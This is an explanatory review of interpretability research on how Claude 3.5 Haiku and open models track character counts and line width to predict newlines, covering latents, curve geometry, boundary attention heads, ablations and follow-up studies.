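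The model receives each token as an arbitrary number, with no information about how many characters the token contains. It therefore has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths on the current line, and infer the permitted width from earlier lines. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped a collection of prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it usually predicted newlines in the right places.

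### Finding out what to look for

The researchers first tried to explain this with probes and by replacing activations, partly to see whether they could manage without latents, but they made little progress. They had not thought to separate the current character count from the line width, and they sometimes probed for a mixture of the two that the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the model to store the width only at newline tokens, and they began by probing for a single direction.

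They then used a dictionary of ten million latents from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. For the "aluminum" prompt, they graphed the active latents and how strongly each one raised or lowered the activity of others. One latent that influenced the newline prediction was active when the previous line had 40 to 60 characters, and another when the current line had 35 to 50. Several such latents were often active together at different strengths, which suggested that the latents were pieces of a continuous curve.

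The researchers saw dozens of latents that seemed vaguely related to newlines, but they could not tell how the latents differed by reading the passages that activated them most. The differences became clear only when they ran the rewrapped prose through the model and plotted each latent's average activation against the number of characters since the last newline.

PCA became useful only after the researchers had learned from the latents to group tokens by character count. They averaged the layer 2 activations over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 centroids, and applied PCA to the centroids. Averaging removes most of the variation from other sources, such as the subject of the text. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance among the centroids, but the count may account for much less of the variance among individual activations.

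### The four descriptions

| Description | What Gurnee and colleagues found | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Ten latents with overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters | Finding the quantities involved |
| Subspace | Six dimensions that hold 95% of the variance among the 150 centroids | Interventions |
| Curve | A twisting line through those six dimensions, with the counts in order | Understanding how the model builds and compares counts |
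| Probes | 150 logistic probes, one per count, with a typical error of about five characters | Reading the weights of individual attention heads |

Each latent covers part of the curve, and those for higher counts cover wider ranges. For most counts, two latents are active. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. In the first three principal components, the curve looks something like a helix, and in the next three it has a more complicated twist. The curve also has ripples, like the curve of historical years in word embeddings.

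A single linear probe could also predict the count after layer 1, with an R² of 0.985. Such a probe can succeed even if the model does not store the count along one straight line. For example, on a helix with coordinates (cos t, sin t, t), a probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers t perfectly, although the points also move in a circle in the other two dimensions.

For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 corresponds to a typical error of about 5.3 characters, roughly the same as for the 150 logistic probes, so probe accuracy does not show which description is better. The more detailed description is better because it explains what later parts of the model do with the count.

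### How the model builds the count

Five attention heads in the first layer produce a rough count of the characters in the line. At the start of a line, each head gives nearly all its attention weight to the last newline, and after a certain number of tokens it spreads the weight over recent tokens instead. Gurnee and colleagues describe one head that makes this switch after about four tokens. While its weight is on the newline, the line must be short, and the head's output points towards counts of 5 to 20. Once none of the weight is on the newline, the line probably has at least eight tokens. Tokens average about five characters, including spaces, so the output points towards 40. The head then adjusts this estimate upwards if the recent tokens are long and downwards if they are short.

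The other heads switch at different points. In a plot of the first three components, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine this estimate, and eleven heads from the two layers reach 0.97. This part of the account is incomplete because the researchers left out the layers' neurons. They did so because attention affected the count four times as much.

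The model counts the length of each finished line in a similar way and stores the result at the newline. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

### How the model senses the end of the line

The model next has to compare the current count with the width. An attention head sets its weights by taking the dot product of a vector calculated from the current token and one from each earlier token. This would not work well if the model stored both numbers along a straight line, because the dot product would multiply them. A count of 40 in a 50-character line would give 2,000, and so would a count of 20 in a 100-character line, though the first line is nearly full and the second is mostly empty.

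When the character count and the line width are points on a circle, their dot product depends on the difference between the two numbers. Suppose each character moves a point by 2°, so that a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. A head that rotates the count forward by 16° lines up the two points. It does the same for a count of 92 and a width of 100, so it responds most strongly when eight characters remain, whatever the width.

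A single circle only weakly distinguishes different numbers of remaining characters. In this example, the dot product of the two points is 1 when eight characters remain and 0.96 when none remain, because the points are then only 16° apart. On a circle where each character moves the point by 6°, they would be 48° apart and the dot product would be 0.67. The extra dimensions of the real curve similarly make the dot product more sensitive to the number of characters remaining. They also keep neighbouring counts distinguishable without the enormous activations that a straight line would need for the highest counts.

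Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this rotation and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths are not closely aligned, with a cosine of about 0.25 at most. After one boundary head's weights transform them, each count's direction lines up almost perfectly with that of a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

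One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its output is similar for 5 and 17. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted that the model would need others, and then found them. Three heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, so each is most informative over a different range. Their combined output forms a curve for the number of characters remaining, and two principal components capture 92% of its variance.

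### How the model decides whether the next word fits

Latents about a third of the way through the model track how close the end of the line is, regardless of the next word. Later latents combine this with the length of the word the model is about to predict. Some are active only if the word is too long for the remaining space, and they make a newline more likely. Others are active if the word just fits, and they make a newline less likely.

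To see how the model combines the two lengths, the researchers averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model, once for each number of remaining characters and once for each length of the next token. Under PCA, the two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If the model added both lengths along the same direction, 8 remaining characters and a 10-character word would give the same total, 18, as 10 remaining characters and an 8-character word. With perpendicular directions, the two cases are different points, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not.

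On real text, a three-dimensional boundary of this kind separated places that needed a newline from those that did not, with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors arise because the model has to predict the next word, whereas the averages used the word that actually followed. The researchers also could not explain how the model handles words of several tokens.

### Removing and replacing the count

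The plots and weights suggest this mechanism, and interventions test parts of it. In one early layer, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading principal components of the 150 centroids from the activations. The model's prediction error rose sharply where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. As a comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Removing a subspace can also damage other features in superposition with it. They thought this less likely here, because the count is present at almost every token and so leaves less room for other features to share its dimensions.

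They next changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. They replaced each activation a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ is the centroid for the true count of 42 and μ_c is the centroid for some other count c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens so that the counts stayed consistent. Changing only the part within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement later in the model, within the two dimensions for remaining characters, also controlled the newline.

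As with the weekdays in Llama, such a replacement shows that the subspace carries the count, but it doesn't show that the model uses the curve's shape. The evidence that the model uses the shape comes mainly from the boundary heads, whose weights rotate the curve.

### Character sequences that disrupt counting

The researchers also used their account to predict a mistake. They looked for other text that affects the counting heads and found that some heads give weight to the characters "@@". In files that record changes to source code, these characters can mark a place where it makes sense to restart the count. When the researchers put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads gave some of their weight to it and the model no longer predicted the newline as before.

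To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect as "@@", the researchers tried 180 two-character sequences. Most lowered the probability of a newline from its original 0.79, but usually left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction much more, and most of these occur in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Sequences that drew more attention away from the newline tended to have larger effects. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly to compare line lengths.

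This resembles the baseball that made an image classifier mistake a whale for a shark, but here the researchers could also observe the heads they expected to fail. The results for the 180 sequences are still correlational. A stronger test would be to restore the heads' normal weights while leaving "@@" in the prompt, and check whether the newline returns.

### The cost of describing a curve in pieces

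Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. They say the latents carry a "complexity tax" because they divide the model into many small parts with many interactions between them. To describe a boundary head with latents, a researcher has to list how each count latent interacts with each width latent, while a description with curves needs only one rotation.

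The curve took much more of the researchers' time, and they could draw it only because they knew which variable to average over. Character count has an obvious scale from 1 to 150. A scale for a concept such as sarcasm is much harder to choose, and a researcher who chose badly might average together things that the model represents separately. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting that the next word is "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues used latents alone. They call for methods that can find simpler structures, such as curves, automatically.

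The researchers saw little sign that larger dictionaries divide the curve into ever smaller pieces. Dictionaries of three sizes produced count latents with very similar ranges, which widened in the same way. The researchers did find some further division. Three latents covered roughly the same range of counts, but one was active for lines of every width, another mainly for wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

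The latents Bhalla and colleagues studied were less stable, but they came from SAEs with different designs. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the stability may also arise because every line starts at zero, which gives the latents a fixed point from which to divide the curve.

### Looking for the curve in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so they looked for the same curve in models with public weights. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several model families. The table gives the share of newlines each model predicted correctly and results for the layer where a linear probe recovered the count most accurately.

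| Model | Correct newlines | Best layer | Probe R² | Centroid variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12%–20% across four sizes | 6 (smallest model) | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of the models also had a smooth curve with the counts in order, so this representation is not unique to Haiku. The curve was usually clearest a few layers later than in Haiku. Size alone did not determine how well a model broke lines. The largest GPT-2 got 19.7% of the newlines right, while the much smaller Pythia-410M got 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the gap comes from differences in training data.

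The two Pythia models show why neither a probe nor a PCA plot is enough to explain newline prediction. A probe recovered the count slightly better from the smaller model, and three principal components captured nearly as much of the centroid variance as in the larger model, but the larger model predicted many more newlines correctly. The smaller model may represent the count but fail to compare it with the line width, or fail to use the comparison.

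Because every line was 150 characters wide, the experiment could not separate the characters so far from the characters remaining. If one is 60, the other is always 90, so a probe for either would work equally well. The choice of width may also have affected the curve's shape. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, Sinii and Balagansky estimated that the curve completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width. PCA tends to turn any smooth sequence into slow waves that span its whole length. Repeating the analysis with lines of 80 and 300 characters would show whether a turn always takes about 155.

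### Labels that missed the count

In public SAEs for Llama and Gemma, Sinii and Balagansky found latents much like those in Haiku. One in Llama was most active about 62 characters into the line, and one in Gemma at about 69. The peaks of the 20 latents that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. The directions of the selected latents also reproduced most of the curve in the PCA plots.

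The automatic labels for these latents often sounded plausible but missed their role in counting. For example, the passages that most activate a latent that is active about 62 characters into a line have only that position in common. Gurnee and colleagues had the same difficulty when they read such passages themselves. In both studies, plotting activation against character count made the role clear, but a researcher would make that plot only after suspecting that the count mattered.

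### Training a model towards the curve

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the ablation in Llama-3.1-8B. Three components accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the centroids at layer 5. Removing them raised the model's average error in placing newlines at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

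They also built a helix from three probes, one for the count and two for its position around a circle. Removing the three probe directions had little effect at widths up to 150, the range used to train the probes. The probes could decode the count, but later layers evidently did not depend on those directions. Some of the truth probes in LLaMA-2 had a similar weakness.

Todd and colleagues then trained Llama further to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions. Llama's average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on newlines. They take this as support for the view that the model counts using a helix.

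Two of their controls weaken that conclusion. When they copied just the helix coordinates from the improved model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from changes outside the helix. When they trained the model to make the count readable along a single straight direction, the error fell to 7.9. This simpler target gave about 90% of the improvement, which suggests that a more accurate count mattered more than its curved shape.

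### The same comparison in other tasks

Neither of these studies looked for heads that rotate one curve against another. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found such heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They first asked the model for sentences with a set number of words and found three heads in layer 18 whose outputs peaked at different distances from the end.

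They then gave the model two random strings of equal length and let it predict where a third string would end. The vectors these heads calculated for the target length and the current position lay on two similar curves. For two of the heads, the vectors matched best when the position was about equal to the target length. For the third head, the best match was slightly offset. The similarities also had the same ripples as in Haiku.

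To test where the model stores the target length, the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of 30- to 50-character strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where layer 18's output resembled its output near the end of a fixed-length sentence. They found the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences and the cells of text tables. This suggests that the model uses the same heads whenever it has to fill a fixed length, but the researchers picked these examples from the strongest matches and did not intervene on them.
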